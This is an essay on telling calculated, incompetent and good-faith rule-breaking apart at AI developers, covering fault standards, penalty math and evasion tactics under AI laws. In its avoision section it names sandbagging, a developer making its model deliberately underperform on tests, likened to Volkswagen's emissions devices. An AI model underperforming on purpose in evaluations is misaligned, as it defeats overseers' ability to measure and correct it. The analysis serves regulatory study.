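# Telling deliberate violations from incompetence at AI companies, and choosing remedies for each

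## Why firms break rules, and why the reason matters

When a regulator or prosecutor finds that a company has broken a rule, their choice of response depends largely on why the company broke it. The company may have expected to profit, tried to comply and failed, or disagreed with the rule. Researchers have worked for about half a century on telling these cases apart and finding a response that suits each. *The Criminology of Regulation* (Simpson and van Rooij, 2026) traces many of these researchers' ideas to criminologists, who had already spent decades studying why individuals offend.

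The problem now arises with AI developers, the companies that train large AI models and release them or sell access to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known, and each has published a safety framework describing how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Suppose one such company has promised in its framework to test every new model before release for whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the law holds the company to that promise. The company then releases a model without running the test.

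A company might release a model without running a test it had promised for several reasons. Its executives may have calculated that a three-week delay would cost more in lost customers than any likely fine. The testing team may have had two vacancies and heard about the release date late, while the launch staff assumed the test had already happened. Or the company's scientists and lawyers may have concluded that the promise did not cover the model because it was a small revision of an older one that had passed. In each case, outsiders see only a model on the market and no test result.

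The executives' decision is calculated noncompliance, a violation that a firm commits knowingly because the expected gain exceeds the expected cost. Most of that cost is the expected penalty, which is the size of the sanction multiplied by the probability that an enforcer catches the firm and imposes it. If releasing three weeks early is worth $20 million and the fine is $300 million, a one-in-ten chance of paying the fine makes the expected penalty $30 million, which is more than the firm gains by skipping the test. At a chance of one in twenty, the expected penalty falls to $15 million, and skipping the test becomes profitable. A priced-in violation is one where the firm has actually estimated the likely penalty and accepted it as a cost of business. The understaffed team shows organizational incompetence, in which the firm lacks the knowledge, systems, staff or coordination to comply.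 The lawyers' reading is good-faith disagreement, noncompliance by a firm that sincerely thinks the rule is unreasonable, unlawful or not applicable to it. Courts use degrees of fault (intent, recklessness and negligence), which do not correspond neatly to these causes.

### Three accounts of the noncompliant firm

The division into three comes from the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz. In the late 1970s they and their assistants interviewed inspectors and enforcement officials at two federal agencies and several Californian ones, along with managers at about twenty companies, including steel foundries, oil refineries and nursing homes. Kagan and Scholz concluded that the answers rested on three unspoken theories of why businesses break the law, each with its own view of the regulator's role. Their sample was not systematic, as they acknowledged, so their work describes kinds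 of explanation but does not estimate how often each is true.

An "amoral calculator" is a firm that wants profit, judges risks competently and obeys the law when obeying is cheaper. The regulator suited to it acts like a policeman, inspecting often, distrusting excuses and imposing penalties large enough to make obeying cheaper. When caught, such a firm should do whatever costs least. It will repair only the fault the inspector found, pay lawyers for as long as delay earns more than they charge, and break the rule again if the penalty is smaller than the gain. Kagan and Scholz added that a calculator that counted its reputation over many years might be hard to distinguish from a good citizen. People who see firms as amoral calculators usually have a short horizon and only legal costs in mind.

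A "political citizen" ordinarily complies, partly out of respect for the law, but its obedience depends on whether the rule makes sense to it. Pollution-control engineers at oil refineries, for example, worked on the subject full time and were willing to dispute the limits for particular pollutants, the models of air flow, and even the health studies behind the rules. The regulator should act as a politician with such a firm, hearing its objection, explaining the purpose of the rule, and amending the rule or granting an exception if the firm is right. A political citizen defends itself openly when caught. It will probably have objected before the breach, have another way of reaching the same end, and obey once it has lost the argument. In the case of the skipped test, the company might have written a memo on why a revision is not a new model and run a smaller check instead.

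The organizationally incompetent firm intends to obey the rules but fails to. Managers don't supervise properly, warnings don't reach senior managers, or nobody has set up a system that would have caught the mistake. The regulator's role is to act as a consultant, explaining the rule and helping the firm build what it lacks. Such a firm will probably be surprised to learn from an inspector that it broke a rule, admit the fault quickly and promise to fix it. It may then fail again elsewhere, because keeping the promise takes the same capacities it lacked before.

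Scholz came to give this last account much more weight. *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (Scholz 1997), a survey of two decades of empirical research, describes managers who lack the time and information to maximize anything. They settle for familiar options that are good enough and attend to the most pressing problems, while other risks grow beyond what they would accept if they knew about them. *Regulation as Delegation* (Bamberger 2006) argues that the routines that make a company efficient can also filter out the information about risk that a regulator cares about, so that well-meaning people together produce a violation none of them chose. According to Bamberger, this happens most where the rule hinders the firm's main business. This makes diagnosis difficult, because a calculating company would skip a safety test that delays a profitable release, but an honest, badly organized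 company would also be most likely to lose track of that kind of test. That a violation saved money is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that anyone calculated the savings beforehand.

An old case shows how calculation and incompetence can be hard to separate. Kagan and Scholz, relying on press reports from 1978 rather than an official finding, wrote that the tire maker Firestone had not run the full range of tests on a new line of tires, apparently in part because its sales officials were anxious to start competing with foreign tire makers. That sounds like calculation, but Kagan and Scholz counted it among corporate blunders.

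It also helps to use the three accounts to explain particular violations, and to be slow to apply one to a company permanently. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, argue that executives have both profit-maximizing and law-abiding selves, and that different ones prevail at different moments. Braithwaite's interviews partly supported this, since managers who admitted widespread lawbreaking in their company or industry still insisted that they took legal obligations seriously. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that some of this was insincere. But Bamberger cites a survey in which 12 percent of chief financial officers admitted misstating results at the request of senior executives, while another 55 percent said they had received such a request and refused. It seems that in many companies, one executive wanted to misstate results and another refused.

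Nobody knows how the causes divide across industry as a whole. Enforcement officials have long repeated a rule of thumb from Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War: 20% of firms obey any rule unprompted, 5% look for a way around it, and the other 75% comply as long as they believe evaders get punished. *Building Better Compliance*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, points out that Bowles had no systematic research behind these figures, and that the United States still doesn't routinely collect data on corporate compliance across the board. Narrower studies suggest a mixture of causes. The legal scholar David Spence, quoted by Bamberger, holds that most breaches of environmental law are "neither rational nor a choice", since the rules are numerous, vague and hard to find. Stafford tested this idea on American hazardous-waste rules in *Rational or Confused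 Polluters?* and concluded that explaining firms' behavior required both calculation and confusion. Some economists would reply that every firm is ultimately calculating. This dispute matters most when the cause of a violation remains uncertain.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

Kagan and Scholz's main conclusion was about error: enforcement that rests on any single account does harm when the violation had another cause.

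A heavy fine gives managers at an incompetent firm more reason to comply, but they were already willing, and the money might have paid for the staff they lacked. A modest fine can still help a firm that had merely overlooked a problem. Scholz reports that workplaces became safer after the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety agency, penalized them, though the size of the penalty made little difference. Scholz and a co-author, Wayne Gray, attribute this to the penalty, though tiny, drawing managers' attention to a hazard they had missed and would have wanted to remove anyway. Such a fine seems unlikely to help a firm that looks for hazards but does not know how to run the test. These were also ordinary administrative penalties, so the finding is not evidence of what a really large one would do.

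Advising a calculating firm has the opposite fault, because it gives the firm time to profit from the violation. A cure period, for example, lets a firm avoid a penalty by fixing a violation within a set time. A developer that expects one can release its model untested, collect the early revenue, and run the test when the regulator's letter arrives. Its expected penalty for a first offence is close to zero. Ayres and Braithwaite state flatly that firms motivated by money will exploit a strategy of pure persuasion. Scholz describes how such firms exaggerate the benefits of their voluntary measures and disguise how far they are from complying.

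*Profitable Misconduct* (2026), an analysis of cases in which deterrence is weak and misconduct pays, concludes that discounts on penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programs can lead to more harm by making misconduct more profitable. The skipped test shows one way this could happen. Skipping the test gains the company $20 million, but a one-in-ten chance of a $300 million fine is an expected penalty of $30 million, so the company does better to run the test. If the company gets half off for having a compliance program, the expected penalty drops to $15 million, and a discount meant for well-meaning firms makes skipping the test profitable for a calculating one.

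A regulator that punishes a firm for breaking a rule out of good-faith disagreement loses that firm's cooperation, and often that of other firms in its industry. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that mostly punitive enforcement breeds an organized culture of resistance in an industry. Firms look for loopholes, the state writes narrower rules to close them, and a mining inspectorate ends up spending more time in court than inspecting mines. The regulator also loses information about where the rule fits badly. Scholz observes that a rule that strikes the right balance for a whole country will be too strict in some places and too lax in others, and the firm that objects may be in one of those places. The opposite mistake is to negotiate with a firm that broke the rule for money but defends itself with a good-faith objector's arguments. The firm may even believe those arguments, since business people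 who broke a rule for money may persuade themselves afterwards that it was unreasonable all along.

Kagan and Scholz blamed technical, bureaucratic and political constraints for keeping enforcers from simply investigating each case and responding to what they find. A Californian official told them that nursing home inspectors had instructions to treat every visit as a potential prosecution, because a change of staff could turn a good home into a bad one within a couple of weeks. Some remedies combine the roles of policeman and consultant, so enforcers don't have to choose between them. A deferred prosecution agreement is a settlement that suspends criminal charges while the firm carries out agreed reforms, with prosecution still possible if it fails to do so. A monitor, an independent person or body that reports from inside the firm on its compliance, can do some of both jobs. Ayres and Braithwaite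 favor responsive regulation, which starts with persuasion and escalates only if the firm does not respond.

### Why AI developers are hard to diagnose

The research above comes from foundries, refineries and nursing homes, and AI developers differ from these in ways that blur the signs.

The largest AI developers spend billions of dollars on computing, so a fine that would change a nursing home's plans is negligible to them. This makes calculated noncompliance cheap. These companies could also hire almost anyone, which makes a plea of incompetence hard to believe. Yet the people who do the compliance work are often poorly equipped. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners who work on the fairness, privacy, safety and similar qualities of AI systems. It found that the work had become more professional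 and routine over the period reviewed, which ended in August 2025, but that practitioners still often lacked expertise, training and support from their organizations. Most of the studies rely on interviews with a few dozen people at most, and they cover industry at large, not just the handful of companies that build the most capable models. The findings make incompetence a believable explanation for a violation at an AI company, but they don't establish that it is the right one in any given case.

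A company's incompetence can be deliberate, as when executives know that the testing team is too small but keep it small because a bigger one would slow releases. Under the definitions used here, this is calculated noncompliance if the executives knew that violations would follow and thought the faster releases were worth it. If the problem never reached them because they were busy with competitors, it is incompetence of the sort Scholz describes. A company's youth may add to the risk. Simpson and van Rooij report that criminologists now treat some phases of a company's growth as riskier than others, and several AI developers are young companies that grew extremely fast.

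The rules are also new and loosely worded. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", a broad term. Bamberger found that regulators of finance, data security and critical infrastructure also wrote broad rules, because the risks varied too much between firms for one detailed rule to fit. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, told financial firms to build data-security systems "appropriate to your size and complexity" and left the details to them. Under wording like that, almost any firm can claim a good-faith disagreement, for example over how much a developer must change a model before it is a new one, or whether a test on an unfinished version counts. An honest company and a calculating one could file the same brief, and the documents that would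 distinguish them are inside the company, where Bamberger notes that regulators have trouble seeing.

Finally, developers cannot fully predict their own products. A model's behavior comes from training, not from code written line by line, so the developer learns what the model can do by trying it out, sometimes only after the public has begun to do the same. Scholz described a version of this problem for new products in general: a company usually discovers an innovation's value long before anyone discovers its harm, and knowledge of the harm tends to be scarce because it benefits everybody and not especially the firm that pays to find it. Harm from a released model is therefore poor evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A skipped test makes it even harder to establish what the developer knew, because the company, and later the enforcer, would have learned from the result what the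 model could do. Without it, the enforcer has to reconstruct the company's knowledge from whatever else its staff wrote down.

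## Establishing the breach and the degree of fault the law requires

An enforcer has to show that a company broke a rule before the company's reasons matter. This can be difficult with AI developers, since they may have written the rule themselves or arranged their business so that it never applied.

In the example of the skipped biological-weapons test, the company's promise could be binding under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The act's heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in more than $500 million a year, according to the law firm O'Melveny's summary, *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to write, publish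 and comply with a safety framework.

The framework must also describe how the developer decides when it has changed a model enough to require a new public report. If the company argues that a release was only a small revision, the enforcer can check that claim against the company's own definition, though the definition may be loose. The company may also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. During those 30 days the public text can be out of date, so an enforcer may need internal documents to learn which rule applied on the day of the release.

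### Keeping to the letter of the rule

A company can also defeat a law's purpose while complying with its wording. Legal scholars call this "avoision", which falls between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) identifies ways companies might do this under the EU's AI Act. It includes only tactics that comply with the Act's wording, run against its intent, and make economic sense for the firm, and it sorts them by what the firm is trying to escape.

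Companies can sometimes avoid a law by changing a product so that it falls outside the law's scope. When the EU began regulating genetically modified organisms, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make similar crops that did not count as genetically modified. An AI company might put a person between its system and the final decision, then argue that the system only gives advice and lacks the autonomy that the Act's definition of an AI system requires. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so the risk may be no smaller.

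Other tactics rely on an exemption. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exception for scientific research in the international whaling rules. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for research, so a firm could move a project into its research division while knowing that the data or the model would probably end up in commercial products.

A firm that can't escape the law may still be able to move into a category with lighter obligations. In 2001, Chrysler imported a vehicle as a passenger car, which spared it a tax on light trucks, and then removed the rear seats so it counted as a light truck under looser environmental rules. The largest AI developers have reason to avoid the "systemic risk" category, which includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A developer could stay under the threshold by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, or spread the training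 over so many devices that nobody could measure the total. It could also choose benchmarks on which its model looks unremarkable.

Yew and colleagues present most of these tactics as hypotheses. They found little documentation of companies using them against the AI Act, which no court had yet interpreted, so their list is more useful as a guide to what enforcers should look for than as evidence of what companies do. Some of the tactics may be illegal, such as sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately makes its model underperform in tests. They compare it to the devices Volkswagen used to cut its cars' emissions during testing. A developer that gave regulators such results in response to a request for information would probably be supplying misleading information, for which the AI Act allows a fine.

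Avoision is usually calculated, but it isn't calculated noncompliance, because the firm has not violated anything. The remedy is normally to change the rule, and Yew and colleagues recommend clearer technical standards and independent risk assessments. But a company that relies on the letter of a rule can lose in court, since judges also consider the rule's purpose. If it loses, its planning documents will show that it studied the rule closely, which makes it hard to plead ignorance, but they won't settle whether the company thought it was complying. Whether the company was open about the tactic can help answer that. A firm that disagreed in good faith would probably have told the regulator how it read the rule, while a firm practicing avoision has a strong reason to keep quiet.

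### What the enforcer must show about fault

Laws differ on whether the enforcer must prove the company's state of mind as well as the breach. The table covers the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| Law | Fault needed for a penalty | Maximum penalty |
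|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, Article 83 | Intent or negligence | 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher; for some duties, 2% or €10 million |
| SB 53 | None, though there is a good-faith exception for statements | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | None, with the same exception | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

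The AI Act's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. European enforcers can therefore fine a big company far more than American states can under these two laws, but must prove more.

The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives the AI Act's text as it stood in July 2026. The Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" broke the Act's rules, failed to supply information, supplied misleading information, ignored a measure the Commission requested, or refused access to a model for evaluation. If the Commission can't prove why a company skipped a test, it may still be able to prove that the company withheld the records, which is itself a ground for a fine. Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to decide whether a breach was deliberate or careless before it imposes a fine. The article does not list intent among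 the factors for setting the amount, though the Commission could presumably treat a deliberate breach as more serious.

The words "intentional" and "negligent" also appear in Article 83(2)(b) of the GDPR, where European regulators have much more experience with them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023). The Court held that member states cannot choose to fine companies without proof of fault, rejecting the position of three governments and the Council of the EU. It reasoned that the GDPR's list of factors for setting fines includes the "intentional or negligent character" of the breach, and that nothing in the list suggests a blameless company can be liable. It also reasoned that different national rules would distort competition.

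The Court set a low bar for fault, however. According to PwC's *ECJ*, a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the law, whether or not it actually was aware. A company that misreads a clear rule in good faith is therefore still at fault. Its good faith helps only if the rule is unclear enough for a careful company to misread. The Court was interpreting the GDPR, and it might not read the AI Act's similar wording the same way.

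Regulators then have to tell intent from negligence. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national privacy authorities, defines intent as both knowledge and willfulness, and tells authorities to infer it from the objective facts of the conduct. Signs of intent include explicit authorization by top management, or a decision to go ahead against the advice of the company's data protection officer or in disregard of the company's own policies. Signs of negligence include human error, late technical updates, and failure to adopt policies or to read and follow existing ones.

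A policy that nobody followed can therefore be evidence of either intent or negligence. In the example, the company promised in writing to run the test and didn't run it. This indicates intent if the executives had seen the promise and negligence if the launch staff never read it. The breach alone can't show which, so the enforcer needs evidence of who knew what.

Only California's Attorney General can sue under SB 53. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* imposes a penalty on a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and it doesn't require proof of intent or negligence. OpenAI allegedly broke this law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

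State of mind does matter for a developer's statements. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose the company in the example announced that it had followed its framework. If its lawyers honestly and reasonably believed that the promise did not cover a small revision, the announcement was lawful. But if a court rejects their reading, the company still broke the law by skipping the test. The launch staff who assumed the test had happened were also honest, but a court might find it unreasonable to announce compliance without asking the testing team. Executives who knew that nobody had run the test could show neither good faith nor reasonableness.

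According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill added this exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Below that maximum, the amount depends only on "the severity of the violation", and it isn't clear whether a deliberate breach counts as more severe than an equally dangerous careless one. By contrast, California's *Business and Professions Code section 16755.1*, an antitrust provision with the same $1 million maximum, requires courts to consider willfulness. A developer could argue that the legislature left willfulness out of SB 53 on purpose, and the Attorney General could reply that "severity" is broad enough to include it.

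New York's legislature copied much of SB 53 but added a higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, $3 million instead of $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original maximums were ten times as large. In the New York State Senate's text, as in California's, the penalty section has no cure period and no test of intent. New York's section also doesn't define a "subsequent" violation, so it is unclear whether two breaches in the same lawsuit would count, or whether a court must have ruled on the earlier one. The higher maximum applies whatever the cause, so a firm that breaks two promises by oversight faces the same $3 million maximum for the second breach as a firm that weighed the consequences and chose to repeat the offense.

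### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company acts through its staff, and in a large one the relevant knowledge may be spread among different people. In the example, the testing team knew it had not run the test and the launch staff knew the release date, but perhaps nobody knew both.

*Deutsche Wohnen* is also the main European case on this. The company, a Berlin property owner with about 163,000 homes, kept an archive of tenants' tax, social security and health insurance data. In June 2017 the Berlin data protection authority told the company it could not tell whether the archive had any safeguard for erasing data no longer needed, and asked it to erase the documents by the end of the year. The company answered that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons, and later promised a new system. When inspectors returned in March 2019, the company said the old archive was out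 of use and the data would soon be moved. In October 2019 the authority fined it about €14.4 million for an intentional breach.

Those facts could fit any of the three accounts. The company may have lacked a system that could erase files, believed that the law required it to keep them, or found delay cheaper than compliance. The authority itself made the finding of intent, and a Berlin court closed the case because the authority's decision had serious defects. In that court's view, German law allowed a fine on a company only if the offense was tied to its representatives or managers. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether national law could require the authority to attribute the breach to an identified person before fining the company.

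The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could not. A company is liable for breaches by anyone acting in the course of its business and on its behalf, and the authority need not name the individual. PwC adds that management need not have committed the breach or even known of it. The Court left the German courts to decide whether Deutsche Wohnen itself had acted intentionally. Authorities may find it almost impossible to trace a failure at a large company to one manager, and the ruling prevents such companies from escaping liability on that ground.

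American courts have divided on whether an enforcer can add together what different employees knew. The answer matters for intent but hardly for negligence, since a company in which nobody connected a missing test with the release date has probably failed to take due care. In 1987 a federal appeals court upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals, and approved the idea that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Other federal courts have since refused to build an intent to deceive out of separate pieces of innocent knowledge. Their objection is reasonable, because adding the pieces together can make a badly organized company look dishonest.

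Some of the knowledge may also lie outside the company. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which developers know a model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it, while customers know the use but not the weaknesses. They add that AI agents, which choose their own means of reaching a goal, can act in ways that nobody at the company foresaw. Legal responsibility for an agent or a machine usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the company took, and Reed and colleagues think this approach may become increasingly unworkable. They would keep the firm that uses the AI primarily responsible but give developers a share that reflects their knowledge and control. The problem is smaller when a developer breaks its own promise, for example to run a test, because whether its staff ran the test does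 not depend on what the model did afterwards.

### How fault changes the size of the penalty

Even where negligence is enough for a penalty, proof of intent can increase it. The EDPB tells authorities to grade a breach as low, medium or high in seriousness, based on factors that include fault, the number of people affected, the damage and the sensitivity of the data. The starting amount for the fine is up to 10% of the legal maximum for a low grade, 10% to 20% for medium, and 20% to 100% for high. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion and a maximum fine of €400 million, the fine for a careless breach graded medium would start at €40 million to €80 million. If proof of intent raised the grade to high, it would start at €80 million or more. Negligence does not reduce the fine, because the EDPB treats it as neutral at best.

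American workplace-safety law grades violations more openly. Congress set a far higher maximum penalty for a "willful" or "repeated" violation than for a "serious" one. A serious violation is one that could well kill or badly injure a worker, unless the employer did not know of the hazard and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. A willful violation involves either intentional disregard of the law or plain indifference to it. An employer that deliberately avoids learning whether it is complying can therefore face the higher maximum without proof that it planned to break the rule. None of the AI laws above has an equivalent category, though it would suit a developer that knowingly keeps its testing team too small.

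Some legislatures require only negligence for a penalty. Under the California Legislature's *Public Resources Code section 42978*, a company owes up to $25,000 a day for a violation that is "intentional, knowing, or negligent", and the court considers willfulness and good-faith efforts to comply only when it sets the amount. The enforcer therefore does not have to prove intent to establish liability, but careless and deliberate violators face the same maximum.

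Federal judges consult the US Sentencing Guidelines when they sentence a convicted organization. The judge first calculates a base fine from the seriousness of the offense, or from the gain or the loss if either is larger. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which determines the range of multipliers for the base fine.

Suppose two firms commit the same crime and each has a base fine of $10 million. At the first, senior executives took part and managers obstructed the investigation. Both facts add points to its score, and the multipliers raise its fine well above $10 million. The second had a working compliance program, reported itself promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility, which subtracts points and cuts its fine to a small fraction of the base. The program and the self-report are evidence that the second firm was trying to obey, so the score roughly separates calculating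 firms from those that merely failed. *Profitable Misconduct* criticizes this kind of discount because a calculating firm can set up a program too. The Guidelines partly guard against this, since a firm normally loses the credit for its program if senior executives took part in the crime.

The score applies only to organizations convicted of federal crimes, and judges may depart from the resulting range. A developer would not receive a score for being fined by the Commission under the AI Act or sued by California under SB 53, but it might receive one for lying to federal investigators about a missing test.

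## Working out whether the violation paid

Once an enforcer has established a breach, it helps to estimate how much the company stood to gain from it. A company that stood to gain nothing probably did not plan the breach for profit, and one that gained a great deal may treat an ordinary fine as a cost of business. Most such estimates start from a model that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968 and later reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974). The model assumes that offenders weigh their expected gains against their expected losses.

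### How large a fine has to be

A calculating firm violates a rule when its gain, B, is greater than the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the probability of a sanction and F is the size of that sanction. To deter the firm, F has to be at least B divided by p. Dividing by p makes up for the times the firm gets away with it. If an enforcer sanctions only one violation in four, the sanction has to be at least four times the gain, or breaking the rule is profitable on average.

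Company A is an invented developer with revenue of $20 billion a year. Like the company in the earlier example, it skips a biological-weapons test it had promised to run. It launches eight weeks early, gains $150 million in total, and faces a 25% chance of a sanction. That 25% might reflect a 50% chance that an enforcer learns of the missing test and a 50% chance that the case then ends in a sanction.

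At a 25% chance of a sanction, one penalty at SB 53's $1 million cap has an expected cost of $0.25 million, one six-hundredth of Company A's $150 million gain. Even if the penalty were certain, Company A would keep $149 million. The break-even fine is $150 million divided by 0.25, or $600 million. That equals the AI Act's cap of 3% of Company A's revenue, so the European Commission could barely remove the incentive, and only if Company A expected the maximum fine. At a 10% chance of a sanction, the break-even fine is $1.5 billion, well above the cap.

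| Chance of a sanction | Break-even fine for Company A | Share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $300 million | 1.5% |
| 25% | $600 million | 3% |
| 10% | $1.5 billion | 7.5% |
| 5% | $3 billion | 15% |

Fines in other fields seem to fall short by similar margins. In The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance*, the law professor Donald Langevoort cites a study of American foreign-bribery cases that found sanctions may be only one-ninth of the optimal size at current rates of detection.

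The formula also assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome. In a later lecture, Becker noted that a state can spend less on catching offenders and keep the expected punishment the same by imposing heavier punishments on those it catches. But he added that people who like risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to a harsher punishment. A 25% chance of a $600 million fine and a 10% chance of a $1.5 billion fine both cost Company A $150 million on average, yet a chief executive who likes risk might well prefer the second.

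Becker wanted to minimize the total of the damage from offenses, the cost of catching offenders and the cost of punishing them, according to Amherst College's *The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*. By that standard, it can make sense to leave some minor violations undeterred. It makes less sense when the violation involves a test meant to prevent a mass-casualty attack, because the possible damage is far larger than the other two costs.

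### What to count as gain and as cost

For an AI developer, the largest gain from skipping a test is often the earlier launch. Company A's $150 million is about $19 million for each of the eight weeks, or 5% of its average weekly revenue. Developers usually save much less on the test itself. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that bringing an AI system into compliance with the AI Act can cost as much as €400,000, a small amount for a company of this size. They also cite an estimate that compliance could add up to 17% to development costs, which could be a significant expense even for Company A.

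A developer that takes training data without permission saves what it would have paid for the data, and an enforcer can sometimes estimate that saving from what competitors paid for similar material. Market position is the hardest gain to measure. Customers who build their products on a model may find it expensive to switch, so an eight-week lead over a rival could bring in revenue for years.

The enforcer has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the company had obeyed. Company A might argue that the test took only three weeks, and that it would have made up the other five weeks by starting earlier. If so, the violation gained it three weeks, worth about $56 million, and the break-even fine at a 25% chance of being fined falls to $225 million.

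Besides any fine, a company that gets caught pays lawyers, loses executives' time and perhaps customers, and may face private lawsuits or restrictions on its business. It may also face model deletion, an order to destroy models or algorithms built with unlawfully obtained data. If Company A expects to lose $100 million in these ways when caught, the fine needed to deter it drops from $600 million to $500 million. Costs it would bear whether or not it was caught, such as repairing a dangerous model after release, instead reduce its gain from the violation.

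These other costs are easy to overestimate. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden that it knew adults were sexually exploiting children through its services. Fortune (2026) reported in August that a further ruling brought the total Meta owed to $942 million. That was about six days of profit for Meta, which made about $60 billion in 2025, and investors seemed unconcerned.

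### How the EPA estimates the benefit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a computer model called BEN to estimate violators' gains since 1984. EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* (2005) explains the method. EPA policy is that a civil penalty should at least recover the economic benefit of the violation. The agency then adds a "gravity" component for the violation's seriousness, so that the violator ends up worse off than companies that complied.

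The user enters what compliance would have cost, when the violation began and ended, and when the company will pay the penalty. BEN then calculates two sets of payments, one for a company that complied on time and one for what the violator actually did. It adjusts both for inflation and for tax, because money spent on compliance reduces a company's tax bill. It then discounts both to the date the violation began, since a company that pays later can invest the money in the meantime. The difference between the two is the benefit on that date. BEN then adds the return the company could have earned on that benefit up to the day it pays the penalty.

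Suppose Company A's test would have cost $4 million, or $3 million after tax, and that its money earns 10% a year, ignoring inflation. If it runs the test a year late, the cost discounted to the original date is $2.73 million, a benefit of $0.27 million. By the end of that year the benefit has grown to $0.3 million. If the company never runs the test, it saves $3 million, which grows to $3.3 million over the same year. BEN's standard settings assume the highest tax rate and quick write-offs for equipment, which lower its estimates and so favor the violator. The EPA uses BEN mainly to negotiate settlements. At trial it relies on an expert witness, because lawyers can't cross-examine a computer model.

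The method is easy to apply to safety spending because it can value the benefit of delaying or avoiding any expense, according to *Ben model*, a description of an early version of the software. If a developer left ten safety jobs empty for two years at $500,000 a year each, it avoided $10 million in spending before tax.

But BEN assumes that the company's revenue would have been the same if it had complied, which is wrong for Company A. BEN would give a benefit of $3.3 million at most, about 2% of the real gain, because nearly all of the $150 million came from the early launch. The EPA calls extra revenue of this kind an "illegal competitive advantage", and gives the example of selling a banned pesticide on the black market. The agency asked for comments on whether it could build a model for such cases, but concluded that they vary too much, so it examines them one at a time. An enforcer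 dealing with skipped AI tests would probably have to do the same in most cases, using the company's sales forecasts and launch plans.

BEN's adjustment for time is still useful. If Company A pays its fine four years after the launch, its $150 million will have grown at 10% a year to about $220 million. At a 25% chance of a sanction, the break-even fine rises to about $880 million, and the AI Act's cap is no longer high enough to cover it.

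Recovering the benefit is also not enough to deter a calculating firm. If Company A repays exactly $150 million one time in four, it keeps $112.5 million on average. The gravity component would have to add $450 million to bring the fine to the break-even point.

One commenter proposed that the EPA charge violators either their economic benefit or the cost of the environmental damage, whichever was less. The EPA rejected this because companies would have an incentive to break the law whenever they expected to gain more than the damage would cost, and because it would be unfair to companies that had complied. The same objection applies to AI developers. A model released without its test may turn out to be harmless, and a penalty based on damage would then be close to zero, so the company would keep the eight weeks it gained.

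### Meta's documents on scam advertising

Outsiders seldom see a company's own version of this calculation. In November 2025 the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz described internal documents about scam advertising at Meta, which develops AI models but earns almost all its money from advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the series, which is Reuters' account of the documents and not an official finding.

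According to that account, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion. It put revenue from ads with clear signs of fraud at about $7 billion a year. In one document, Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion and treated fines as certain. According to another, from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that "present higher legal risk", which almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The same document stated that Meta's leadership had decided to act only in response to impending regulation, rather than voluntarily agree to vet advertisers more closely.

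In Becker's terms, p was close to 1 and F was at most $1 billion. B was less than the $7 billion, which is revenue, but even if only a fifth of that revenue was profit, one year's gain would have exceeded the penalty. Meta also appears to have limited what it would spend on compliance. According to a February document, the team that vetted advertisers in the first half of 2025 could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million.

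Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said the company had later arrived at a lower figure, which he declined to give. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and he denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. These points give reason to doubt the size of the gain, but they do less to explain why someone at Meta compared it with the cost of a settlement.

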